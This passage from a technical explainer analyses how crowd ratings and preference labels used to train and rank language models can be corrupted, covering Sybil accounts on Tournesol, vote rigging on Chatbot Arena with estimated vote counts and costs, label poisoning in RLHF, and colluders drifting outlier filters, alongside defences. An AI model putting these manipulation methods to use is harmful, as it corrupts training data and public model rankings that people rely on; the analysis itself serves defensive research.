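units of trust, however many accounts they open. For anyone else, the limit is four times their own score. An account has no trust at all unless a chain of vouches connects it to a pretrusted contributor.

Four units could still do harm, because an account needs a trust score of only 0.1 to enter the reference group that sets the common scale. If a pretrusted colluder vouches for 13 fake accounts that all vouch for one another, each fake account gets a trust score of 0.102. If the 14 accounts also compare enough videos, one person holds 14 of the group's 100 places.

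### A cap on untrusted votes

Ignoring every account without trust would shut out most newcomers, and Tournesol's users didn't want that. Solidago instead gives untrusted accounts some weight on each video, up to a cap. It adds up the trust scores of everyone who compared the video, counting private judgements at half weight. The extra weight it can give to contributors beyond their trust scores is at most

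$$2 + 0.1 \times \text{trusted weight}$$

Solidago raises everyone with a low trust score to the same minimum weight, which is as high as the cap allows, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows how 1,000 fake accounts with no trust affect first a video that ten fully trusted people have also judged, and then a video that nobody else has judged.

| | Ten trusted contributors | No trusted contributors |
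|---|---|---|
| Total weight of the fake accounts | 3 | 2 |
| Weight of each fake account | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Fake accounts' share of all weight | 23% | 100% |
| Largest shift in the score at *L* = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The fake accounts hold all the weight on the second video, but the regularised pooling step limits how much two units of weight can move the score. The resulting score of 0.2 is just too low for a recommendation, and opening another million accounts would not change this.

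Suppressing a good video is easier. If the ten trusted people all give the first video a score of 1, its pooled score without the fake accounts is 0.25, because upward pulls are a quarter as strong as downward ones. That gives a displayed score of 24, enough for a recommendation. The fake accounts can pull the pooled score down by the full 0.3, to −0.05. One person with a thousand untrusted accounts can therefore stop a video from being recommended even if ten trusted people all liked it. This becomes harder as more trusted people judge the video, because the fake accounts' maximum share falls towards one eleventh.

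Many fake accounts also reduce the influence of genuine newcomers, because both groups share the same cap. If three newcomers join the ten trusted people, each newcomer gets a full vote. If the 1,000 fake accounts then join, each newcomer's vote shrinks to 0.003.

Hoang and colleagues tested Solidago on simulated users, repeating each test with 100 random seeds. Trustworthy users had broadly similar preferences, while untrustworthy ones scored everything the opposite way. As the share of trustworthy users grew, the pooled scores correlated more closely with the true ones. With a small *L*, the correlation was positive "even given a majority of trustworthy users". This is presumably a mistake for *untrustworthy* users, since "even" wouldn't make sense otherwise. When most users were trustworthy, a larger *L* gave more accurate scores.

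The simulation assumed that every pretrusted user was trustworthy and that untrustworthy users vouched only for one another. No chain of vouches led from a pretrusted user to an untrustworthy one, so every untrustworthy user had a trust score of zero. The test therefore measured how well the voting cap works when the trust scores are right. It did not cover colluders who obtain a pretrusted address or persuade an honest person to vouch for them.

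By September 2024, after a year of using Solidago, Tournesol had scored more than 35,000 videos. Each video had appeared in about 11 comparisons on average, so the fixed allowance of 2 units matters for many of them. Hoang and colleagues report that several active users noticed an improvement, but they did not collect feedback systematically or measure resistance to real attacks.

### Paid contributors who submit AI answers

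Vouching and email checks don't stop a real, verified person from pasting each task into a language model and submitting its answer. Contributors who use the same model this way make the same mistakes, even without coordinating.

Suppose 60 out of 100 people rate an answer themselves, and their ratings average 50 points with a standard deviation of 15. The other 40 all submit a rating of 62 copied from the same model. The mean rises by 4.8 points to about 55. The median rises to 62, because 47 of the 100 ratings are expected to fall below 62 and the next 40 are exactly 62. An outlier filter would keep the copied ratings because they are less than one standard deviation from the honest average. Recruiting more people from the same labour market would not change the error.

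A developer who ranks contributors by agreement would find that the 40 agree with each other perfectly. Spot checks work better because they compare the copied ratings with an outside judgement. Steinhardt and colleagues' guarantee holds however unreliable contributors behave, even if they copy a model, as long as enough other people make independent errors. If the copied ratings match the manager's well enough for the algorithm to use them, the selected items will still be good on average. The danger is errors that are rare overall but concentrated on one subject. If the model misjudges a topic that makes up 2% of items, a random check of 100 items has a 13% chance of missing the topic entirely and otherwise usually includes only a few examples.

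The manager also has to judge the sample without the model's help. Otherwise the check would confirm the model's mistakes and count careful people who disagree with it as unreliable.

### Whose preferences the trusted people represent

In Steinhardt and colleagues' model, "reliable" means agreeing with the manager. Suppose the majority of 70 and the minority of 30 in the religious custom example split the same way on many similar answers, and the developer assumes that at least 30% of contributors are reliable. Either group is then large enough to count as the reliable one, so the same crowd data would give the manager the preferences of whichever group he or she belongs to.

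Meister and Valiant present this as a useful feature. In their example, a company wants to know what students like, but its large set of customer ratings doesn't record who the customers were. It hires a few students to rate a random sample of products, then uses their ratings to identify students' preferences from the whole dataset. If an AI developer has its own staff do the spot checks, it is likewise finding the preferences of people like its staff, even if most of the data come from the public.

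Charikar and colleagues' definition suggests a remedy, since it requires the verified data to come from the distribution that the developer wants to learn about. A developer who wants to learn what people in general prefer should choose trusted contributors at random from the general population, and check their identities and how carefully they rate without relying on their opinions. Recruiting and checking such a sample costs more than asking employees.

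Tournesol chooses its pretrusted contributors by email domain, which favours people at certain institutions. On a video with 1,000 units of trusted weight, everyone else can add at most 102 units, or 9% of the total, even if 50,000 genuine people have judged it. Vouching extends trust to more people, but people vouch for those they know, so a community with no links to the pretrusted group is still left out.

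A developer can avoid choosing one trusted group by giving up the single pooled result. The protocol in Christiano (2014), *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, uses the outcomes of past interactions to help users decide whether to interact with each other or with things such as films. Its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can each do nearly as well as if they had known from the start whom to trust and what to choose. If a share α of users is honest, the average honest user's total loss after *k* rounds per user is of the order of *k*^(2/3)/α times the largest possible payoff. With α = 0.5 and a constant of 1, the loss per round is a fifth of that payoff after 1,000 rounds. After eight rounds it equals the whole payoff, so the guarantee offers no useful protection to people who contribute little.

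Christiano's protocol also assumes verifiable identities, because every dishonest account can add to the honest users' losses. It produces no common ranking, so it would be better suited to adapting a model to each user than to training a single model for everyone.

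## Pairwise comparisons from untrusted contributors

Vouching and email checks work the same way whether contributors rate items or compare them, but trimmed means and outlier filters do not. A rating of 100 stands out among ratings in the sixties, but a comparison has only two possible values, so a false vote for B looks just like an honest one.

Trimming pairwise votes exaggerates the majority's preference even when every contributor is honest. Suppose people compare answers from two language models, A and B, and 100 honest votes split 70 to 30 in favour of A. In the Bradley–Terry model, A's lead is the log-odds, ln(70/30) = 0.85. If a developer counts each vote for A as 1 and each vote for B as 0, a 20% trimmed mean drops 20 votes for each model. The remaining votes split 50 to 10, and A's lead nearly doubles to ln(50/10) = 1.61. At 30% trimming, no votes for B remain.

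### One fit for everyone or one for each contributor

The developer can look for unusual contributors instead of unusual votes. Suppose the 100 votes came from ten contributors, who each compared the models ten times and preferred A seven times. An eleventh contributor adds 20 votes for B. If the developer pools all the votes in one fit, as reward-model training usually does, the count becomes 70 to 50 and A's lead falls to 0.34. If the eleventh contributor added 40 false votes instead of 20, the models would tie.

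Alternatively, the developer can fit a lead for each contributor and take the median. The ten honest contributors each have a fitted lead of 0.85. The eleventh never chose A, so this person's fitted lead is minus infinity. The median stays at 0.85 because it depends only on the order of the fits. As a compromise, the developer can keep the pooled fit and cap each contributor's weight at ten votes.

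| Method | Ten honest contributors | Eleventh adds 20 votes for B | Eleventh adds 200 votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled fit | 0.85 | 0.34 | −1.19 |
| Pooled fit with capped weights | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Median of individual fits | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Real contributors would not all choose A exactly seven times, but the median can stay the same when their counts vary. If the counts were 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, the median would still be 0.85 with or without the eleventh person.

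However, individual fits are noisy. If someone has a 70% chance of preferring A each time, a fit to ten of their comparisons has a standard error of about 0.69, compared with 0.22 for a fit to all 100 votes. Taking the median of many such fits reduces the noise, but it can't remove the bias that arises when each person has made only a few comparisons.

For example, suppose thousands of people with this 70% preference each compare the models twice. About 49% choose A both times, 42% choose each model once, and 9% choose B both times. The median person chose each model once, so the median lead is zero, and recruiting more people would not change it. If everyone makes only one comparison, each person's fitted lead is plus or minus infinity.

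Individual fits therefore need a *prior*, an assumption about each person's preference that counts as extra data. The simplest prior adds one imaginary vote for each model to each person's record. This makes every fit finite, but it reduces the lead of 0.85 to 0.69 and leaves the false tie in place. Splitting the two imaginary votes 70 to 30, like the population, raises the median lead in the two-comparison example to 0.41. But the developer has to estimate that split from other contributors' votes, so corrupted contributors can distort it, as they can distort the population slope in PEBS.

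Comparing more models requires more data from each person. To place 100 models on one scale, a contributor must make at least 99 comparisons that link them all. Tournesol fits each contributor's scores separately before pooling them, but a leaderboard can't do the same for visitors who cast only a few votes.

### How many votes move a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena fits one Bradley–Terry model to all users' votes. Two studies from January 2025 estimated how many false votes it would take to change the ranking. Both worked offline, adding simulated false votes to about 1.7 million real votes from the site.

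*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) considers attackers who want to promote or demote one model. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, but the researchers found that attackers could usually recognise the target model's answers. Their simulation assumed that attackers did this with 95% accuracy. The table shows how many false votes moved each of the top five models by one place.

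| Starting place | Votes the model already had | False votes to move up one place | False votes to move down one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,514 | – | 557 |
| 2 | 20,071 | 696 | 454 |
| 3 | 77,509 | 903 | 3,125 |
| 4 | 19,307 | 1,236 | 163 |
| 5 | 47,703 | 322 | Not given |

The researchers summarise these results by saying that fewer than 1,000 votes can move a model one place, although two of the figures are higher. Each figure is between 0.7% and 6.4% of the votes the model already had, and under 0.2% of all votes on the site. This small number of votes is enough because models near the top have similar scores. If the second-placed model had been winning 60% of its comparisons, 696 extra wins would raise its win rate only to 61.3%.

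Models with few votes are easier to move. The lowest-ranked model tested, in 129th place, rose four places with 381 false votes, while moving the fifth-placed model to the top took 3,127.

These vote counts understate the work, because the site chooses the two models at random and most pairs don't include the one the attackers are targeting. Moving a top-five model by one place took between 10,000 and 196,000 prompts, most of which led to no vote. Limiting prompts per account is therefore a more useful defence than the vote counts suggest.

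Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that attackers can raise their model's rank by voting on pairs that don't include it. Because one pooled fit produces all the scores, a vote for a third model over a rival lowers the rival's score. In a simulation with 129 models and 20,000 false votes, attackers raised their model by about four places on average when they voted only on pairs containing it, and by about ten when they voted strategically on every pair. They gained five or six places even when their model never appeared.

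Min and colleagues write in their abstract that hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, but the average gain of ten places took 20,000 votes. They count a vote for every pair the attackers judge, so their totals are comparable with the other study's prompt counts, not its vote counts.

The false votes therefore affect the scores of models other than the ones compared. When a developer instead takes the median rating of each item, a false rating affects only the score of the item rated.

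### Defences tested on the leaderboard

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that in January 2025 Chatbot Arena already had bot detection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. The site's operators said at the time that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. The researchers estimated that an attack would cost about $440 if the site had no defences. Logins and rate limits raise the cost because attackers then need many accounts.

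A statistical check compared each account's votes with those expected from ordinary users. It identified attackers who voted at random on pairs that didn't matter to them, but missed those who followed the published ranking on such pairs. Adding random noise to the published scores made the second group detectable, but more noise made the public ranking less accurate.

Min and colleagues tried filtering out votes that contradict the models' past results. The filter discards a vote if the existing scores gave the losing model more than a 70% chance of winning. With this filter, strategic voting on every pair still gained six or seven places.

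Like trimming, the filter also distorts honest voting. Suppose A has a 75% chance of beating B. A quarter of honest voters prefer B, and the filter removes all their votes, so every new vote it keeps for this pair is a win for A. If B has improved since the old scores were computed, the filter will hide much of the improvement.

### Reducing the effect of labels that fit badly

A reward model scores answers from their text, so unlike a simple vote count, it can measure how surprising a label is. Let *g* be the model's score for the answer the contributor chose minus its score for the other answer. If *g* is −4, the model assigns only a 1.8% probability to a person preferring the chosen answer.

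*Trimmed likelihood* drops a fixed share of the labels that fit worst, fits the model again and repeats until the same labels stay out. The developer has to choose the share in advance. This approach suits the fixed corrupted share assumed in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. (The attacker there can alter the items as well as the labels, as Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) note in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.)

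In the example with 70 votes for A and 50 for B, dropping the 20 worst-fitting labels removes 20 votes for B and restores the honest lead of 0.85. But the same totals would arise if 100 honest votes were tied at 50 each and someone added 20 for A. Dropping 20 votes for B would then turn a tie into a clear win for A. No method can distinguish these cases using only the 120 labels. Knowing that one account supplied 20 of the votes for B would help, as would comparisons of A and B with other models.

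R³M, by Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keeps every label but gives each one its own correction term δ:

$$P(\text{the reported choice}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(g_i+\delta_i)}}$$

A large positive δ lets the model account for a label as an error instead of changing the scores to fit it. Each correction costs λ|δ|, so the method makes one only where it improves the fit enough. The best correction for each label has a simple formula:

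$$\delta_i = \max\left\{\ln\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}-1\right)-g_i,\;0\right\}$$

If λ is 0.5, the logarithm is zero, and R³M corrects every label whose *g* is negative until it looks like an even choice. In an ordinary fit, a label's pull on the scores grows as the label becomes more surprising, up to a limit. R³M caps this pull at λ.

*Hölder-DPO* goes further and makes the pull fall towards zero for very surprising labels. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, call this the *redescending* property and prove that DPO and four existing variants lack it. Their training loss for *N* labels is

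$$-\frac{1+\gamma}{N}\sum_i p_i^{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_i p_i^{1+\gamma}$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each reported choice, and γ is normally 2. The table compares how strongly labels pull in each method, relative to a label for an even choice.

| *g* | Expected share of such choices | Ordinary fit | R³M, λ = 0.5 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 88% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
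| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 12% | 1.76 | 1 | 0.18 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 1.96 | 1 | 0.005 |

Both methods can treat honest disagreement as error. With λ = 0.5, R³M fits a lead of 1.30 instead of 0.85 to the honest 70–30 split, and a lead of 0.59 to the corrupted 70–50 split. Hölder-DPO does worse on this example because, at γ = 2, a vote for A raises the fitted lead as much as a vote for B lowers it, whatever the current lead. The 70 votes therefore always outweigh the 30, and the fitted lead grows without limit. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their loss uses a coarse approximation of the quantity they want to minimise.

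### What the pooled defences assume and achieve

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the mean squared error in R³M's reward gaps is at most of the order of (*s* + *m*)/*n*, where *s* is the number of corrupted labels, *m* is the number of rewards to estimate and *n* is the number of labels. As data accumulate, this bound approaches zero only if *s* grows more slowly than *n*. For instance, corrupted labels could rise from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million, but not to 10,000 in a million, which is the same 1% share. If a constant 10% of contributors are corrupted and everyone supplies the same number of labels, the bound never approaches zero.

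The theorem also sets λ to 1/*n* in a formula that averages the loss over *n* labels, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 on each label's correction. With that weight, any correction would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the loss, so all the corrections are zero and R³M gives the same result as an ordinary fit. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why R³M would do better.

Bukharin and colleagues first tested R³M on three simulated robots, using labels generated from the tasks' true rewards. They added three kinds of error to the labels, such as giving too much weight to the end of a movement. R³M did better than standard training on every task with every kind of error. They also combined it with DPO to train the language model Llama 2 7B on dialogue and summarisation. An AI judge, Claude 3, rated the outputs better than those of ordinary DPO, both with the original training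 data and after the researchers flipped some labels at random.

Fujisawa and colleagues assume that fewer than half the labels are wrong and that a correct model would give almost no probability to the wrong ones. The second assumption, called *tail contamination*, fails when honest people split 70 to 30, because the minority's labels are reasonably likely under a correct model. Their first test avoided this problem by having another AI model label pairs of film-review texts by sentiment and keeping only pairs with a clear difference.

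The researchers then flipped 10–40% of the labels at random. Hölder-DPO outperformed the other methods at each level and could also estimate the share of wrong labels. Its estimates were accurate when up to 20% of the labels were flipped, but when 40% were flipped, it estimated 24%. At the 40% level, 93% of the labels it flagged had been flipped.

A test on OASST1, a multilingual set of conversations, also used 40% random flips. GPT-4 judged each trained model's answers against the preferred answers in the dataset. With an 8-billion-parameter model, Hölder-DPO won 63.1% of these comparisons and ordinary DPO won 58.0%. With a 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 64.7% and 60.2%. Neither test included deliberate flips, which can do more damage.

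Fujisawa and colleagues also applied the method to Anthropic's HH dataset, a widely used set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, without altering any labels. The method estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. When the suspected labels were removed before training, GPT-4 judged the resulting models more favorably for every training method tested, including ordinary DPO.

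That figure doesn't show that a quarter of the contributors' choices were mistakes. The researchers inspected the removed examples and often found that both answers gave information in response to a harmful request that a model should have refused. People might sincerely disagree about which of two unacceptable answers is worse. GPT-4's approval of the cleaned data also doesn't show whether the people whose labels were removed would approve of it.

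### Trusting, ignoring or inverting a contributor

The pooled defences ignore who supplied each label. *TriTrust-PBRL*, the method of Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learns a trust value α for each contributor together with the shared rewards *R*:

$$P(\text{contributor } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k(R_i-R_j)}}$$

A positive α means the contributor tends to choose the answer with the higher reward. If α is near zero, the contributor's choices have almost no effect. If α is negative, each choice counts as evidence for the other answer, so a contributor who is reliably wrong is as informative as one who is reliably right. Crowd-BT, an older method for ranking a fixed set of items, can also correct reversed votes. Two recent methods, RE-PO and RGPO, estimate contributors' reliability when training language models.

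Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value in the formula leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so two opposite solutions fit the data equally well. One of them gives the colluders positive trust values and inverts everyone else's comparisons. Hosseini and colleagues choose between the two by starting with all rewards at zero and all trust values equal. The first step is then close to an ordinary pooled fit, and the larger side determines its direction. Later steps raise the trust values of contributors who agree with that direction.

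They tested this on simulated contributors, who each supplied 256 comparisons. With three reliable contributors and one adversary, who tended to choose the worse item, the method found the right solution in all 200 runs. With one reliable contributor and three adversaries, it failed in all 200. When they started the rewards at large random values, the method succeeded in only 36% of runs with three reliable contributors and one adversary.

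In a larger test with ten contributors, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable contributors outnumbered adversaries. Contributors who answered at random had little effect on the result, so three reliable contributors might be enough to overcome two adversaries even if the other five answer at random.

The method would be easier to manipulate if contributors made different numbers of comparisons. In the running example, suppose the eleventh contributor casts 41 votes for B. If the first step gives every vote equal weight, B wins by 71 to 70. The method would then treat the eleventh contributor as reliable and invert the votes of the ten honest contributors. Capping each person's weight in the first step would prevent this.

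Hosseini and colleagues also trained simulated robots and animated figures on four control tasks. With three reliable simulated contributors and one adversary, their method learned good behaviour where PEBBLE, a standard method that weights all contributors equally, failed. Their method also did better than methods that look for individual bad labels. The experiments used no human contributors or language tasks.

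When the data are people's preferences, inverting a contributor's choices could do more harm than excluding them. Suppose most contributors prefer long answers and a few consistently prefer short ones. On comparisons where length is the main difference, the minority's choices will usually disagree with the shared rewards, so these contributors may receive negative trust. The method would then treat their choices as further evidence that people like long answers. A colluder who votes honestly on 99 comparisons and lies on one would keep nearly full trust.

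### Contributors who misreport to get what they want

As with ratings, someone who sincerely prefers one result may be able to get it by misreporting other preferences.

When contributors compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks items by their total number of wins. Suppose five people each compare answers A, B and C. Three prefer B to A and A to C, and two prefer A to B and B to C. B ranks first with eight wins, A has seven and C has none. If the two people who prefer A falsely report that they prefer C to B, B drops to six wins and A ranks first with seven, even though three of the five people prefer B to A.

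Kleine Buening and colleagues study this problem for models trained on several people's comparisons. Each of *k* contributors gives a personal weight to each feature of an answer, such as warmth or detail. The developer wants the answers with the highest average utility, but contributors may compare answers as if they had different weights.

The researchers prove that two existing methods are open to manipulation. In one of their examples, adapted here, the first contributor cares only about warmth and the second only about detail. The model can give answer *a*, with 0.5 units each of warmth and detail, or answer *b*, with 0.75 units of warmth and no detail. If both are truthful, *a* has the higher average utility, 0.5 compared with 0.375.

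The first contributor can pretend to dislike detail as much as they like warmth. The false dislike cancels out the second contributor's preference, and the developer chooses *b*. This raises the first contributor's utility from 0.5 to 0.75 and reduces the second's to zero. In a more extreme case, a single contributor makes the result almost as bad as possible by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

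Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method that prevents all such manipulation (a "strategyproof" method) achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best possible average utility, where *k* is the number of contributors, so at most a tenth with ten contributors.

The proof uses a form of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting. In this form, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. Suppose the rule always follows the first of ten contributors, who values answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0.99. The other nine value X at 0 and Y at 1. The rule chooses X, with an average utility of 0.1, when Y would have given 0.999. A rule limited to two fixed options does badly whenever both are poor.

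The bound describes the worst case, so a strategyproof method could do much better on ordinary preferences. It also assumes that contributors can have any preferences the feature weights can express. The bound does not apply to the median of ratings because the median is strategyproof only for single-peaked preferences.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that comes close to strategyproofness under further assumptions. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a contributor's reported choices most probable. The method has four steps:

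1. Fit each contributor's feature weights separately.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each fit.
3. Take the median weight for each feature, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the way of answering whose utility is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

The last step makes the method *pessimistic*, which protects against choosing something that only looks good because the data are thin.

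The first assumption is that utility is a weighted sum of known features. The second is that the model can adjust each feature independently, so the achievable combinations form a box. Answers *a* and *b* violate the second assumption, because more warmth means less detail. In a box, the best policy sets each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and its minimum if its weight is negative. If the fits are exact and the number of contributors is odd, the median weight has the same sign as most contributors' weights. The method then amounts to a majority vote on each feature, and nobody can gain by voting against their own preference.

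With a limited number of comparisons, the fits contain errors and misreporting may bring a small gain. For a contributor who makes *n* comparisons about *d* features, the gain is at most of the order of

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The coverage factor κ is smaller when the comparisons provide information about every way the model might behave. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. If κ and the unspecified constant both equal 1, limiting the gain to 0.1 with ten features takes 1,000 comparisons from each person.

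The guarantee for everyone's average utility is weaker. The shortfall from the best possible result is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+\kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Adding contributors reduces the first term but increases the second, unless each person also supplies many more comparisons. With ten features and every constant equal to 1, reducing each term to 0.1 takes 1,000 contributors who make a billion comparisons each. A tighter analysis might reduce that number, but no PRISM participant supplied more than 144 ratings.

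The first term also depends on the median weight approaching the mean as more people join, which happens if opinion is symmetric. Suppose 60% of contributors have a weight of +0.1 on some feature and 40% have a weight of −1. The mean is −0.34, so the developer should minimise the feature to maximise average utility. The median is +0.1, so the method maximises the feature instead, however many people take part.

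## Feedback loops when pooled statistics are reused

Developers often collect ratings in rounds and carry statistics over from one round to the next. The spread of January's ratings may set the outlier threshold for February's, and a contributor's past agreement with the panel may set the weight of their next rating. A *feedback loop* exists when a pooled statistic determines how much later ratings count and those ratings then update the statistic. An estimator that works well on a single batch can become badly inaccurate in such a loop, sometimes even when all contributors are honest.

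### A spread that shrinks

Suppose honest ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a filter removes those more than 2 standard deviations from the mean. The surviving ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.88, because the filter has cut off the tails. If the developer uses 0.88 to set the next threshold, the filter cuts fresh ratings at 1.76 instead of 2, and the survivors' standard deviation falls to 0.82. With *sₜ* for the spread in round *t* and *k* for the threshold in standard deviations, the recursion is

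$$s_{t+1}=\sqrt{1-\frac{2c_t\,\varphi(c_t)}{2\Phi(c_t)-1}},\qquad c_t = k\,s_t$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(*c*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *c*. This is a calculation for ideal data, not a finding from real ratings. A developer who filters one large batch over and over gets the same sequence.

With a threshold of 2 standard deviations, the estimated spread settles near 0.73 of its true value. The filter then cuts at 1.45 true standard deviations and discards about 15% of honest ratings instead of 5%. On a slider where honest ratings average 60 with a standard deviation of 15, an honest rating of 85 passes in the first two rounds and fails in the third.

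| Threshold *k* | Honest ratings lost in the first round | Spread after settling | Honest ratings lost after settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13% | 0 | All |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.73 | 15% |
| 2.5 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.98 | 0.31% |

The spread shrinks toward zero at any threshold *k* up to √3, or about 1.73. Ratings spread evenly between −*c* and *c* have a standard deviation of *c*/√3. A normal distribution has more of its ratings near the middle, so the ratings kept between −*ks* and *ks* have a standard deviation below *ks*/√3. If *k* is √3 or less, that bound is no larger than *s*, so the spread shrinks every round. At *k* = 1.5, the spread falls to 0.16 after ten rounds, and the filter rejects 81% of honest ratings.

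Colluders can speed this up by submitting ratings that look normal. If 10% of contributors always report the exact mean, a filter with a cutoff of 2 standard deviations settles at a spread of about 0.50 and rejects 31% of honest ratings.

The loop disappears if the developer computes the spread from all the ratings, including those the filter rejected. This calculation includes outliers, so a robust spread such as the rescaled MAD is safer than the standard deviation. Computing the rescaled MAD from only the accepted ratings weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. With a threshold of 2, the spread still shrinks to 0.93, and the filter rejects 6% of honest ratings. At that threshold, the developer can also divide the standard deviation of the accepted ratings by 0.88, but this factor is correct only for normally distributed ratings.

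### A centre that drifts

A filter can also keep its width and move. Suppose it accepts any report within a distance *r* of the current centre *c*, and the average of the accepted reports becomes the next centre. Colluders with a share ε of the reports give the highest value that the filter allows, *c* + *r*. If the honest mean is zero and the filter rejects no honest report, the next centre is ε(*c* + *r*). The centre stops moving when this equals *c*, which gives

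$$c = \frac{\varepsilon r}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.2 and *r* = 30 points, the colluders move the centre by 6 points in the first round. They can report slightly higher values in the second round, and the centre eventually settles at 7.5.

The formula understates the drift once the filter starts to reject honest reports. As the centre rises, the filter's lower edge rises too, and the filter removes honest people who gave low ratings, which raises the centre further. The table assumes large samples, normally distributed honest reports with a standard deviation of 1, *r* = 2 and an unbounded rating scale.

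| Corrupted share | Mean, first round | Mean, by the formula | Mean, after settling | Median, after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 25% | 0.52 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.86 | Never settles | 0.71 |

Once the share of colluders passes a threshold between 25% and 26%, the mean no longer settles at a nearby value. With 30% colluders, it moves 2 standard deviations in eight rounds. The filter then rejects half of all honest reports, and the drift speeds up. On a slider that ends at 100, colluders cannot submit higher ratings, which limits how far the mean can rise. The drift is much smaller if the developer recentres the filter on the median of the accepted reports.

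*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) mathematically analyzes a filter that watches network traffic for attacks. The filter accepts a data point if it lies within *r* of the average of earlier points. An attacker who knows the current average sends points at the edge of the accepted range, all in the same direction, which shifts the average until the filter accepts something it should have rejected.

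How quickly an attacker can move the centre depends on which accepted points the filter keeps. If it starts with *n* clean points and averages every point it has accepted, *i* attack points can move the centre by at most *r* × ln(1 + *i*/*n*). If it keeps a fixed window of *n* points and discards an average or random point for each new one, the centre moves by *r* × *i*/*n*, in expectation if the choice is random. With *n* = 1,000, moving the centre by three radii takes about 19,000 attack points if the filter keeps every point and 3,000 if it uses the window. In simulations, the centre still moved linearly with the number of attack points when the filter discarded the stored point nearest to each new one, a rule that had seemed likely to help. The movement was faster when the data had more dimensions.

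When the filter remembers all past data, each new point counts for less and less, which makes the filter safer but also slower to adapt to changes in honest data. Preference ratings have the same problem because language models improve, and an average of every rating since the project began will lag behind the answers that contributors now see.

These first results assume that the attacker sends every new point. Kloft and Laskov also considered an attacker who controls only a share ν of them. If the filter accepts all the honest points, the expected displacement after *i* updates is

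$$E(D_i)=\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}\right]\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

in units of *r*. With ν = 0.05 it can never exceed 0.053, however long the attack lasts, and with a window of 1,000 it gets halfway there after about 730 updates. The limit is the same as in the formula for ratings above.

To deal with honest points that the filter rejects, Kloft and Laskov add an alarm. If the filter rejects more than a share α of honest points, the system loads a safe earlier state and stops updating for a while. The displacement then stays below

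$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

which is 0.32 for ν = 0.2 and α = 0.05, compared with 0.25 if the filter never rejected an honest point. They tested their analysis on 2,950 recorded web requests and 69 attacks, so their experiments contain no ratings.

A rating platform doesn't know which rejected reports are honest, but a rise in the total rejection rate can suggest that the filter is rejecting more of them. In the example with 20% colluders, the filter rejects 3.6% of all reports at the start and 8.8% once the mean has settled. Every colluder's report passes, so the whole increase comes from honest reports. A platform that only looked for suspicious ratings might mistake the increase for a sign that the filter was catching more manipulation.

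### Reputation based on agreement

Many systems give more weight to contributors who agree with the pooled result. The result and the weights then depend on each other. *Iterative filtering* computes both, starting with equal weights and averaging the ratings for each item. It then measures how far each contributor's ratings are from the averages, gives closer contributors more weight, and averages again, repeating until the numbers settle.

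When each pooled estimate sets the weights for the next, whether the estimates settle somewhere sensible depends on the formula for the weights. Suppose six honest people rate an answer 50, 56, 62, 68, 74 and 80, and four colluders rate it 90. The honest mean is 65, and the mean of all ten is 75. If the first estimate is 75 and each weight is 1 divided by the squared distance from the current estimate, the person who gave 74 starts with a weight of 1, while each colluder has 0.0044. The next estimate is 74.22. That person is now only 0.22 points away, so their weight rises to about 20, and the estimate converges to 74 with almost no effect from the other nine ratings.

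The person who gave 74 was no more accurate than anyone else and happened to be closest to the starting point. The same procedure ends at 68 if it starts from 65, and at 90 if it starts from 85. Real systems average each contributor's distance over many items, which makes this locking less likely, but it can still happen when people have rated only a few items.

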